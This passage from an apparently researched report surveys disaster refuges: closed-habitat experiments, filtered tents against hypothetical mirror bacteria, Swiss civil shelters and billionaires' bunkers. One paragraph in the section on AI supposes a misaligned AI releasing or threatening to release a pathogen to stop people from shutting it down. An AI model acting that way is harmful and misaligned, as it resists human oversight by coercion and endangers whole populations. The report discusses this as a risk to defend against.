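China has made most of the progress since then. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a 370-day experiment, Lunar Palace 365, at Beihang University in Beijing from 10 May 2017 to 15 May 2018. The sealed building held 500 cubic metres of air, and two teams of four took turns living in it, for 60, 200 and then 110 days.

The teams grew 35 kinds of plant on 120 square metres of stacked shelves. They fed leaves and fermented straw to mealworms and ate the mealworms for protein. Microbes broke down faeces and plant waste, which returned carbon dioxide to the crops. The habitat regenerated all its oxygen and water and 73 per cent of its food by dry weight, for an overall closure of 98.2 per cent.

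As in BIOS-3, water accounts for much of the high figure. Solid waste was the weakest part. About a third of it did not break down, and the teams compressed and stored some of what was left. The researchers warn that any habitat that imports food must also export an equal mass of waste, or some elements will gradually accumulate.

The researchers also disturbed the system on purpose. The second team produced about 10 per cent more carbon dioxide than the first, and after it moved in, the gas rose past 3,000 parts per million. That level slowed crop growth, which made the problem worse. The researchers brought the gas back down by changing the hours of light and the rate of fermentation. Over the year, carbon dioxide averaged 1,241 parts per million and peaked at 4,131, or 0.41 per cent, far lower than in BIOS-3.

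In the final month, the experimenters cut the power three times, for two, three and four hours. Carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million each hour and returned to normal within a day of the lights coming back on. At 300 parts per million an hour, carbon dioxide would have risen from its average level to 1 per cent after about 29 hours and to 4 per cent, a dangerous level, after a little over five days. A refuge would therefore need a backup such as chemical absorbents, or a very dependable power supply.

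The table compares this run with others. Food shares are by dry weight, except Biosphere 2's, which is a share of the crew's overall diet.

| Experiment | People inside | Length | Crop area per person | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, third run | 2 | 5 months | 32 m² | 77% |
| Biosphere 2, first mission | 8 | 2 years | about 250 m² | just over 80% |
| Closed Ecology Experiment Facility, Japan | 2 | 28 days | 75 m² | 92–95% |
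| Shenzhen, China, 2016 | 4 | 180 days | 65 m² | 55% |
| Lunar Palace 365 | 4 | 370 days | 30 m² | 73% |

The Shenzhen crew had twice as much crop area per person as the Beijing teams but grew a smaller share of what they ate, so lighting, crop varieties and skill evidently matter as much as area. The run that produced the largest share of its crew's food was also the shortest, which left little time for a crop to fail.

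### Isolation with stored food

Some simulations test people rather than life support. In NASA's CHAPEA programme, two crews of four volunteers have each spent 378 days in a 3D-printed house in Houston, living as if they were on Mars. The first crew came out in July 2024 (SciTechDaily, *Life on Mars*, 2024). The second finished on 31 October 2026, according to *NASA Invites Media to Crew Completion of Yearlong Mars Simulation* (Low, 2026). *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes life without windows, outside sounds or real-time calls home.

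The volunteers eat mostly packaged food, grow a few vegetables, and don't rely on crops to renew their air. Space.com's *A year in isolation* describes similar Russian studies, including a 366-day simulated Moon mission and an earlier 520-day simulated flight to Mars with six people. These studies are evidence that small, carefully chosen groups can tolerate a year or more of confinement. They provide little evidence about whether the same people could also keep a farm and its machinery going, which took up much of the working day in Biosphere 2.

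For many refuges, stored food may be enough. At NASA's 1990 figure of 0.62 kilograms of dry food per person per day, 150 people would eat about 340 tonnes in ten years. But in studies of space food that De Micco and colleagues cite, vitamins C and B1 fell to inadequate levels within three years at room temperature. Colder storage and a small salad garden would help. A shelter could also do without most air-renewal equipment if the outside air were safe after filtering.

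### Decades without outside help

Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025), in *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, conclude that no country has yet demonstrated a fully closed habitat that also recycles its nutrients and human waste. They cite estimates that engineers would need four to eight years of operating experience before they could rely on one. NASA was building a large test habitat, BIO-Plex, but cancelled it after a change of plans in 2004 and later demolished it. By 2025 China had the only official programme aiming at a complete system. Porterfield and colleagues have a reason to stress the gap because they are arguing for more American funding, but the record of experiments supports them.

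That record is also short. The main crewed runs in Krasnoyarsk, Arizona, Beijing and Shenzhen add up to a little over five years, and in that time Biosphere 2 ran short of oxygen. Even if nothing had gone seriously wrong, the true rate of serious failures could plausibly be as high as one every two years.

The machinery in a sealed habitat would probably fail before the living things. Salisbury and colleagues argue that most people wrongly expect the opposite. Algae and crops can regrow from a few survivors, but someone has to repair a broken pump or lamp. BIOS-3's design let technicians change its lamps from outside, through the ceiling. A refuge could stock spares, but seals, sensors and electronics deteriorate in storage, and a faulty batch could fail all at once. Making new ones would take industries that even New Zealand lacks. Survivors on Earth might be able to salvage parts from the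 surface, which settlers on Mars could not do.

The crops would also have to last. De Micco and colleagues consider seed production essential for long missions, because a crew that cannot produce good seed will eventually run out of it. Diseases could also build up over many generations of plants in the same few rooms. The Krasnoyarsk scientists did not study viruses.

No one has been born in a sealed habitat. The volunteers in Lunar Palace were healthy and between 24 and 30 years old, and those in BIOS-3 had helped build the system. A permanent community would include infants, pregnant women and old people, and its need for food and oxygen would change with every birth and death. In Lunar Palace, a difference of about 10 per cent between two teams of four upset the composition of the air for weeks. A larger population would smooth out such changes, but no experiment has kept more than eight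 people inside for longer than a few hours, and Hanson's minimum for recovery is a hundred people.

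## Filtered shelters against engineered pathogens

A shelter that only has to keep out germs can be far simpler than a sealed habitat, because the people inside can breathe filtered outside air. In most pandemics even a filtered shelter would be excessive, because a disease that spreads between people cannot reach an island that has closed its borders in time. Purpose-built shelters are easier to justify against a germ that lives in soil and spreads in dust, such as the mirror bacterium, which biologists have described but nobody has yet made.

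### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are almost always left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already build mirror-image DNA and large mirror-image proteins, some of which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of such parts. Evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

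Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. WHO warns that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might therefore miss mirror bacteria, as might the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that mirror bacteria could live on the few nutrients in blood that have no handedness, such as glycerol, and multiply until they caused sepsis or blocked blood vessels. He compared the effect to everyone losing their immune system, and said that wind from an infected tree could kill.

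Snyder-Beattie imagines that released mirror bacteria would be present almost everywhere in trace amounts but would not take over the soil, because they would have less to eat than ordinary bacteria and could not acquire useful genes from them. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 per cent, but not more than 80.

A few antibiotics have no handedness either and should still work. But Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US antibiotic production, including what farms use, would cover about a tenth of the US population. People would have to take the drugs every day for life, and nobody could treat the world's forests and crops.

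In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not pose extraordinary danger. According to Snyder-Beattie, most of the scientists who once wanted to build mirror bacteria now support the taboo against doing so. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying, and that experts thought the work would take another 10 to 30 years.

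Formal rules are only beginning to appear. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but it does not yet cover privately funded work. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* project is drafting recommendations on where to set limits. Setting them is difficult because some steps towards a mirror cell are useful and safe in themselves. Some scientists would stop at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins.

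Prevention has unusually good prospects in the case of mirror bacteria, which do not exist and seem to offer little benefit to anyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners an advantage.

### A shelter that lets in one germ in a hundred trillion

In *Last Line of Defense* (2024), Ulrik Horn, an engineer who previously worked in wind power, proposes a shelter for use if prevention fails. It is a plastic tent, much like those that "bubble hotels" rent to tourists, and a fan keeps it inflated with filtered air.

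He began by working out how many bacteria the filters might face. A person needs at most about 20 cubic metres of fresh air a day, which he doubled to be safe. The highest count he found in a dust storm was about 10⁷ live microbes per cubic metre, and he assumed that the air would contain that many mirror bacteria all year. For four people, the calculation is

4 × 40 m³ × 365 days ≈ 58,000 m³, rounded up to 10⁵ m³

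10⁵ m³ × 10⁷ bacteria per m³ = 10¹² bacteria

Horn assumes that a single inhaled bacterium would kill its host and then everyone else in the shelter. He therefore wants at most a 1 per cent chance that even one gets through in a year, which means stopping all but one in 10¹⁴ (10¹² / 0.01). Engineers call this a 14-log reduction, because each "log" is a tenfold cut.

The filtration target depends heavily on the dust-storm figure. If mirror bacteria were present only in traces, as Snyder-Beattie expects, and their average concentration were ten thousand times lower, a 10-log reduction would be enough. Horn worries instead that plants could die, soil could erode and dust storms could become common.

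No single filter comes close to a 14-log reduction. The high-efficiency (HEPA) filters that Horn describes stop 99.95 per cent of particles, so one in 2,000 gets through. Placing several in a row multiplies their effect if each works as well as the first.

| Filters in a row | Share of particles that get through | Log reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 billion | 9.9 |
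| 4 | 1 in 16 trillion | 13.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 quadrillion | 16.5 |

Manufacturers rate HEPA filters at the particle size they catch worst, about 0.3 micrometres. Later filters in a series should therefore perform as rated, even if the particles that pass the first one are the hardest to catch. A leak around the edge of a filter is a more serious danger, because it would let particles of every size past.

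The best evidence comes from the Cold War, when American plants that handled plutonium passed their exhaust air through several HEPA filters in a row. Horn reports that tests at Los Alamos found an average reduction of 12 logs and a worst case of 10. (In a later comment he gives 13.) These results fall short of his target. With 10¹² bacteria outside, a 12-log system would let in about one a year on average, with a 63 per cent chance of letting in at least one. A 10-log system would let in about a hundred. Horn is fairly certain that better filtration can close the gap.

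The tent relies on positive pressure. The air inside is at a slightly higher pressure than the air outside, so it flows out through any small hole and carries particles with it. Horn calculated that the chance of a particle drifting in against the flow through a hole half a millimetre wide was practically zero. A cleanroom specialist agreed, but Horn found no experiment that had tested this anywhere near 14 logs. A wind gust of about 46 kilometres an hour exerts roughly 100 pascals, which could exceed the tent's positive pressure and force dust in, so the tent has to stand inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

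Horn's cost estimates are low for a refuge.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Plastic tent | $10,300 |
| Water steriliser | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Solar panels, batteries and other off-grid power | $12,000 |
| A year's food for six people | $7,200 |
| Protective suit | $2,000 |
| Hydrogen peroxide generator for the airlock | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$46,400** |

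The total comes to $7,733 per person for six people. It covers only materials, including one suit but not a well. It assumes a simpler, roomier tent than the four-person model, which Horn expected to sell for $39,000 without power, food, a suit or a peroxide generator. The filter and tent prices come from suppliers, but Horn estimated the water and waste costs himself. He planned to build and test the first unit in early 2025.

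### Food, exits and numbers

The filters are the best-tested part of the design. Water is harder to make safe, because a millilitre of badly polluted water could contain 10⁸ bacteria. Heating that cut their number by a factor of 10¹⁰ would still leave about ten in every litre, so Horn recommends drawing water from aquifers that surface water takes more than a century to reach. The waste system has to discharge up to 50 litres a day without letting anything flow back.

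Horn thinks entering and leaving the shelter may be the weakest point. The best suit he found lets in one particle in 50,000. In air as contaminated as he assumes, its wearer would inhale about 170 bacteria in an hour. Horn suggests that 7 logs of protection would be enough for so short a trip, but the wearer would still inhale almost one bacterium on average, and his own 1 per cent standard would require about 9 logs. His best precedent is laboratories' practice of moving germ-free mice between cages through tunnels sterilised with hydrogen peroxide vapour. He proposes using similar tunnels between shelters and vehicles, and making trips at times of year when there are fewer bacteria in the air.

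Readers of Horn's proposal raised a larger difficulty. If mirror bacteria killed crops and wild plants, people in perfectly clean tents would still starve once their stores ran out. Judging by the sealed-habitat experiments, growing all their food indoors would take roughly 50 square metres of brightly lit crops per person, which would not fit in a tent in a garage. Horn accepts that food is probably the harder problem and leaves it to researchers on emergency food. He sees the shelters as a way to keep people alive until others make it possible to live outside again.

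One reader also asked how anyone could prove the shelters worked, since people carry bacteria of their own and there are no mirror bacteria to test with. Horn replied that engineers could use harmless dust of the same size. Dust would work well for finding leaks, but it would be hard to demonstrate 14 logs directly. Testers would have to send about 10¹⁴ particles at the filters to expect one to get through, which would take about 170 years at dust-storm concentrations and the shelter's normal airflow. They could use a much denser cloud, or test each filter separately and multiply the results, though multiplying assumes that nothing makes the filters fail together.

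Many shelters could also fail at once. If the electricity grid went down, every fan that depended on it would stop once its batteries ran out, and every tent would lose its pressure. Horn hopes governments would protect the workers who run the grid, and he suggests solar power as a backup. A fault in one manufacturer's filters could also affect thousands of shelters.

Horn thinks a few hundred shelters could hold the minimum number of people needed for the species to survive, but that keeping an industrial society going would take far more. He expects extra units between those two numbers to add little. The same reader thought only millions of shelters would make a difference, and that nobody would pay for them or train their occupants before a disaster. Horn compares the shelters with lifeboats, which save some people in some shipwrecks, and would call it a success if 70 per cent of the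 units worked. He would like governments to keep a plan for making them quickly. This would be cheap, but it would work only if the bacteria spread slowly enough for factories to build the shelters and lorries to deliver them.

### The SHELTER Weekend and the cost of a bunker

Horn's cheap tent followed several years of interest in much more expensive refuges. In *Bioweapons shelter project launch* (2022), Horn expected a refuge to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and pointed out that nobody could test it in a real catastrophe. He recalls an earlier estimate by Snyder-Beattie of $100 million to $300 million. A team later specified an "ultimate bunker", and Horn used similar past projects to estimate its cost at $200 million to $20 billion, including about twenty years of operation. For $200 million, one could buy the materials for roughly 4,300 tents, enough for about 26,000 people, though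 with only a year's food.

In a preliminary scoring of ideas, Horn's 2022 project had already rated an underground bunker (5.3) below isolated communities such as small islands (7.8) and sealed homes with cleaned air (7.0).

Participants in the SHELTER Weekend, which Vaniver attended in August 2022, reached a similar view. About 25 people with a professional interest in shelters met at Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, when the FTX Future Fund had a great deal of money for such projects. When Vaniver asked who would personally live in a shelter or move their family into one, nobody raised a hand. Yet without permanent occupants, a shelter could be infected by latecomers, as Jebari feared, and its faults could go unnoticed for years. Islands already offered what a bunker would provide. The settlers of Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, once went 18 years without outside contact.

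Vaniver liked one new idea, a farm on a remote island where young people could do their national service under strict quarantine. The farm would always be occupied, and each person would need to go through quarantine only once. Vaniver wrote to a lobbyist about it, but FTX collapsed soon afterwards, and nothing seems to have come of the plan.

Janne Korhonen's *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* (2022) is the longer report about the weekend. He concluded that a shelter able to save even a small group from an otherwise fatal catastrophe was probably infeasible, and that escape hatches for the rich would probably raise overall risk by weakening the sense that everyone shares the same fate. He wrote that "the best shelter is a functional society." The two ideas with the most support were protecting important facilities, such as vaccine factories, and helping isolated communities on their own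 terms.

The warning about mirror bacteria came more than two years after the weekend and weakens one of the weekend's main arguments. Vaniver reasoned that walls and distance are enough because diseases need physical proximity to spread, but mirror bacteria in windblown dust or migrating birds might reach Pitcairn however strictly the island closed its harbour. Beckstead had doubted that any catastrophe would kill all the world's isolated peoples but spare the people in a purpose-built refuge. A severe release of mirror bacteria is the clearest candidate so far for such a catastrophe. The other objections remain, because nobody has shown that people would move into a shelter in time or what they would eat after the first few years.

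### Protecting ordinary buildings instead

Snyder-Beattie's own plan, which he calls the "four pillars", would protect people where they already live and work. It consists of protective equipment, cleaner buildings, early detection of new pathogens, and medical treatments. The first three are meant to keep society running until the treatments are ready.

The main equipment is an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask. It costs less than $50, lasts about 20 years in storage and can go six months without a new filter. It stops about 99 per cent of particles in both directions, so if two people wear them, only about one particle in 10,000 passes from one person to the other. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles. A government would need enough masks for the people who run power stations, water systems and hospitals while others stayed at home. He estimates that there are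 between 12 and 45 million such workers in the United States.

Those workers would also need clean places to eat and sleep. Snyder-Beattie wants a guide that would let ordinary people make a building 1,000 to 100,000 times cleaner within two weeks, perhaps with improvised filters and furnace fans. Other options include propylene glycol vapour, which is used in theatrical fog machines and disrupts the membranes of pathogens. He thinks the first three pillars could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

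Against a disease that passes between people, the four pillars look much better than tents. They would protect far more people at a lower cost per person, and they would keep hospitals and factories open. Horn agrees that sealed shelters are the wrong response to an ordinary pandemic. But at the airborne concentration of mirror bacteria that Horn designs for, someone wearing a respirator all day would inhale about two million bacteria, and someone in a building with a 5-log reduction would inhale about 2,000. The four pillars would work against mirror bacteria only if the air contained far fewer of them, or if people could survive inhaling some. Nobody knows whether either is true, and the answer matters more to the choice between the two plans than their costs do.

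Both men put prevention first. Horn writes that most efforts should go into preventing a mirror catastrophe, and that he works on shelters because his skills suit them better. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and spends most of his budget on it. He had put the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 per cent, and thinks that the near-consensus among scientists has since reduced it by a factor of two to four. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, that halves the first factor once or twice, mostly by persuading a small number of researchers. It would be hard to find a shelter programme that reduced the risk as much with so little effort. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies".

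The value of any backup also depends on the size of the risk that remains. Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1 to 3 per cent chance, within our lifetimes, of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival. In a forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01 per cent. A programme that halved the risk would lower the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points if the true figure were 1 per cent, and by 0.005 percentage points if the forecasters were right.

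### What AI changes

AI could make it easier to build dangerous organisms. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of scientists, and Snyder-Beattie agreed in the 80,000 Hours interview that good advice from AI models might one day let a much smaller group do comparable work. Models that anyone can download are a particular concern because their developers cannot control how people use them. Snyder-Beattie also fears that researchers will stop just short of building a mirror cell, and that AI systems will then help someone else finish it.

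Money and materials are still obstacles. Some scientists estimate that creating mirror bacteria would cost about $500 million. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. AI would have to cut the cost more than a hundredfold for one year of such a budget to cover it. An attacker would also need physical ingredients, so Snyder-Beattie favours requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers' orders. But the forecast of 10 to 30 years depends on the pace of research, and AI that sped up laboratory work would shorten it.

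In August 2026 the Trump administration was reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut, amid fears of AI-enabled attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The U.S. government's July policy sets up a group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. It generally lets researchers design new organisms on a computer, but its restrictions apply once they propose to make one. This puts most of the burden on laboratories and suppliers, which is sensible as long as the physical work remains the hardest part.

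A misaligned AI system could also be the attacker. Because it cannot catch a disease, it might release a pathogen, or threaten to, so that people don't shut it down. Snyder-Beattie suggests that good defences could help deter such an attack by making it less likely to succeed. This argument supports stockpiling respirators and protecting buildings widely. It gives much less support to sheltering a few hundred families in plastic tents, because the attacker could follow the first release with a second attack and would only have to cut open the tents or disable their fans.

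## Swiss public shelters and the private bunkers of the wealthy

If a shelter cannot hold everyone, somebody has to decide who gets in. Switzerland has mostly avoided this decision by building a shelter place for every resident. Other governments have built bunkers for senior officials, and some wealthy people have built or bought their own.

### A place for every resident

A 1963 law gives each of Switzerland's nine million residents, including foreigners and refugees, the right to a shelter place, according to Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024). Daniel Jordi of the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) writes in Zivilschutz Schweiz's *Werterhalt und Weiterentwicklung* (2026) that the country has about 370,000 private and public shelters. Most are concrete rooms in the basements of houses and apartment blocks, where people keep wine and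 skis in peacetime.

Property developers pay for much of this. A new residential building with 38 or more rooms must generally include a shelter, with two places for every three rooms. The owner of a smaller building usually pays a fee to the canton (the regional government) instead. Since January 2026 the fee has been CHF 1,400 per place, based on what a shelter adds to the cost of construction, according to BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025). The owner of a new building with 30 rooms would owe CHF 28,000 for 20 places. The cantons spend the fees on public shelters and repairs. They had about CHF 880 million available, or roughly CHF 100 per resident, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Council wants to modernize ageing shelters due to wars*.

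A country that starts building shelters late faces much higher costs. Germany has public shelter places for fewer than 1 per cent of its people, and most of those shelters no longer work. Gebbeken (2025), in *Die deutsche Schutzraumstrategie*, puts the cost of covering the whole population at €200 billion to €800 billion, or €2,000 to €10,000 per place. He adds that if Germany only restored its old capacity, it would immediately have to decide who was allowed in.

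Swiss shelters protect against blast, heat and radiation, and their filters remove chemical and biological agents, according to BABS's *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten*. Engineers design them to withstand a blast pressure of 1 bar, about three times what destroys most ordinary houses, but people sheltering directly under a nuclear explosion would still die.

The authorities plan for stays of a few hours to several days. That is short, but most of the radiation from fallout fades quickly. Its strength falls roughly as

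R = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and t is the number of hours since. After two days about 1 per cent of the original rate remains, and after a week about 0.2 per cent. Where fallout was heaviest, even that could make it unsafe to stay outdoors for long.

Residents bring their own supplies. The government recommends about a week's food and nine litres of water per person, according to a fact sheet from Ottenbach, a municipality near Zurich. An astronaut uses about 3.3 litres a day for drinking and food, and at that rate nine litres would last less than three days.

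The shelters could keep millions of people alive through the first week of a nuclear war, but those people would then face the same failed harvests as everyone else. The shelters are therefore not refuges of the kind that Hanson and Jebari proposed. Still, a country where most farmers, engineers and doctors survived would have a much better chance of coping with the shortages than a few dozen people in a silo.

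### Old fans and missing staff

Some of the shelters are more than forty years old, and their fans and gas filters are wearing out. Swissinfo reported on an earlier plan to abolish private shelters with fewer than seven places, partly because nobody still made their ventilation units. Machines of the same age and design tend to wear out together, which is a gradual form of common-mode failure.

The Swiss government approved new shelter rules on 22 October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Inspectors visit each shelter at least once every ten years. If a shelter is forty or more years old when they inspect it, the canton must now have its worn parts and equipment replaced within five years. Extensions and conversions of buildings also count as new construction, so their owners have to build shelter places or pay the fee. Where a district has fewer places than residents, the authorities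 can require shelters in smaller apartment buildings too. Public shelters without bunks and dry toilets must get them.

The federal government pays separately for about 1,000 protected facilities that house command staff and civil defence units. Renewing those it still needs will cost about CHF 220 million over fifteen years, and annual spending will rise from CHF 9 million to CHF 15 million by 2029.

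The civil defence staff who would have to assign places and run the public shelters may be harder to find than money. Civil defence had 57,000 members at the beginning of 2025, against a target of 72,000, and could have only 50,000 by 2030, according to Bluewin's *From 2026, all conscripts up to the age of 40*. The government has raised the maximum age of service from 36 to 40, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to raise maximum civil defence age to 40* reported.

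Owners have five days to clear out a shelter and set up its bunks and toilets, according to BABS's *Shelters for the population*, and officials announce shelter assignments only when the security situation calls for it. The plan therefore depends on a crisis building gradually, whereas an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Commuters might also be far from their assigned shelters, so BABS is studying simpler ones for city centres. These would protect against splinters, debris and blast from conventional weapons, but not against nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

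Switzerland has never needed its whole shelter system, and its largest rehearsal went badly. In the 1970s, engineers fitted out the two Sonnenberg motorway tunnels in Lucerne to shelter 20,000 people. During a five-day exercise there in 1987, crews had trouble closing the 350-tonne blast doors. The city later reduced the shelter to about 2,000 places. Small basement shelters have fewer ways to fail, and a jammed door in one would endanger dozens of people instead of thousands.

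### Bunkers for officials

During the Cold War the United States chose whom to protect mainly by their jobs. It built a bunker with about 1,100 beds for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. The bunker stayed secret for thirty years, until the journalist Ted Gup described it in *The Washington Post* in 1992, and the government then gave it up. It was about 400 kilometres from Washington. Congress might have been able to reach it in time when the main threat was bombers, which took hours to arrive, but missiles left far too little time.

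The case for such bunkers is that a surviving government can coordinate relief and negotiate an end to a war. It can also order retaliation, which may deter an attack in the first place. These reasons justify protecting officials but not their families. Garrett Graff recounts in *Raven Rock* (2017) that Chief Justice Earl Warren handed back a bunker pass when he learned there was no place for his wife. A plan that requires key people to leave their families behind may lose some of those people when an attack comes.

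Private buyers can bring their families, but nobody has asked them to perform a public function in return.

### What private buyers get

The Survival Condo is a former Atlas missile silo in Kansas. Its developer, Larry Hall, bought the silo for $300,000 and spent nearly $20 million converting it into fifteen underground floors of apartments, with a pool and a cinema. When Evan Osnos visited for a 2017 article in *The New Yorker*, a full-floor apartment cost $3 million and a half-floor apartment $1.5 million, and Hall had sold every unit except his own. Hall said the building could support 75 people for five years.

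The Kansas bunker cost $20 million to build, or about $267,000 for each of its 75 places. That $20 million would pay the Swiss fee for more than 10,000 places, although Swiss places are meant for stays of days and the Kansas ones for years.

Vivos, a California company, offers more basic shelter in South Dakota, where it leases out 575 concrete bunkers that the US Army once used to store ammunition. When the site opened, a 99-year lease cost $25,000 plus $1,000 a year, and the price has risen since. Tenants usually get an empty shell, so their protection depends largely on what they install. The company advertises room for more than 5,000 people, but the geographer Bradley Garrett found few living there when he visited for his book *Bunker* (2020). Some tenants have since sued Vivos or complained to the state about its fees and services.

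The best-documented private shelter is on Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg's ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Planning documents that *Wired* obtained in 2023 show an underground shelter of about 465 square metres, with its own energy and food supplies and a metal door filled with concrete. *Конец света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, puts the estate at more than 930 hectares after further purchases, and its cost at over $300 million.

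According to Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, Zuckerberg called the structure a "little shelter" in an interview with Bloomberg and denied that it was a doomsday bunker. The documents show its size and construction but not its purpose. A reinforced basement makes sense on an island that a hurricane devastated in 1992, but preparing for a hurricane does not require an independent food supply.

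| | Who gets a place | Number of places | Price | Planned stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss shelters | Every resident | About 9 million | CHF 1,400 fee per place | Hours to several days |
| Survival Condo, Kansas | Buyers | Up to 75 | $1.5 million to $3 million per apartment | Up to 5 years |
| Vivos, South Dakota | Tenants | Over 5,000, according to the company | From $25,000 plus annual rent | Depends on the tenant |
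| Zuckerberg's shelter, Kauai | The owner's household and guests | Not public | Part of an estate costing over $300 million | Not public |

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, bought 193 hectares in New Zealand in 2015, but in 2022 the local authorities refused permission for a lodge there partly hidden in a hillside. Writers often list Starbase, the Texas town that grew up around Elon Musk's rocket site, as a billionaire refuge, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed that Musk founded it to survive a catastrophe.

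### What AI leaders have said

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had "guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water" and gas masks, as well as land at Big Sur in California that he could fly to. In the interview, he talked about an engineered virus and nuclear war as well as AI. Antibiotics, masks and iodide make more sense against the first two, though articles today often present his preparations as being for an AI disaster.

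Altman has since described reinforced concrete basements that he would not call a bunker. In October 2026 he confirmed to *Vanity Fair* that his ranch can run without outside utilities and said he had a survivalist outlook, but denied owning a bunker with weapons on the walls. He said at a *Wall Street Journal* event in 2023 that none of his preparations would help if something went wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

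Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Karen Hao reports the remark in *Empire of AI*, citing people who were present (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*). In this account, Sutskever thought the scientists would need protection from attacks by people, because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology. He added that using the bunker would be optional. There is no public evidence that OpenAI built one.

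Some of Anthropic's early employees have considered buying remote land in the United States as a retreat in case AI goes wrong, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in 虎嗅网's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Considering a purchase is weaker evidence than a planning document, and the report does not show how many of them bought land.

Two German publications returned to the subject in late 2026, and news sites abroad repeated their articles. Most of the personal details were old. *Der Spiegel*'s November article, as Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) summarises it, drew on Altman's list from 2016 and described the ranch on Kauai much as *Wired* had. The newer material concerned company emergency planning rather than bunker ownership. It described AI companies rehearsing their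 response to a cyberattack on banks, power stations and water supplies. Axios had reported on such exercises in October.

*Bild*'s December article repeated the claim that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some protection against a global catastrophe. RT's *Búnkeres, islas y planes espaciales* (2026) attributes the figure to Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who offered "fifty-plus percent" as a guess about his acquaintances in Osnos's 2017 article. *The Bunker Class* (Stacy, 2026) quotes him comparing buying such protection to buying a holiday home, so his guess included ordinary houses in places like New Zealand. In a report for a Russian state broadcaster, *Миллиардеры из Кремниевой долины строят бункеры на случай апокалипсиса*, Петров (2026) dropped Hoffman's name and presented the nearly ten-year-old guess as a statistic, writing that "by some estimates" every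 second billionaire had bought a secluded plot or a fortified site.

### Getting in and staying alive

Private bunkers tend to be far from the cities where their owners live. Hall told Osnos that armoured trucks would collect residents from up to 400 miles away. At 60 miles an hour, a truck would take almost seven hours to reach the farthest residents and another seven to return. An owner in California would need an aircraft, a pilot willing to leave home, and an open runway. A pandemic would leave more time to travel, but it would also raise Jebari's problem of infected latecomers. Owners who moved in at the first sign of trouble would avoid both problems, but they would respond to many false alarms.

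They would also need people to guard the door, treat the sick and repair the pumps. In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), the American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes how five very rich men paid him to talk about the future of technology. The conversation soon turned to their bunkers, and one asked how to keep control of his guards after "the event", when money might be worthless. They discussed special locks on the food supply and disciplinary collars. Rushkoff suggested that the best way to keep a guard loyal later was to pay for his daughter's bat mitzvah now. In an extract in the German monthly Blätter, he recalls that the men laughed but seemed slightly annoyed that he wasn't taking them seriously enough.

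Rushkoff does not name the men, so nobody can check the story, but keeping guards loyal would be a real problem. An owner's authority rests on contracts, banks and courts, which might no longer exist. The guards would have the weapons and know how the building worked. Giving them and their families permanent places would help, but the bunker would then need more food. Swiss residents would have less of this problem because they would mostly shelter with neighbours who have the same right to be there.

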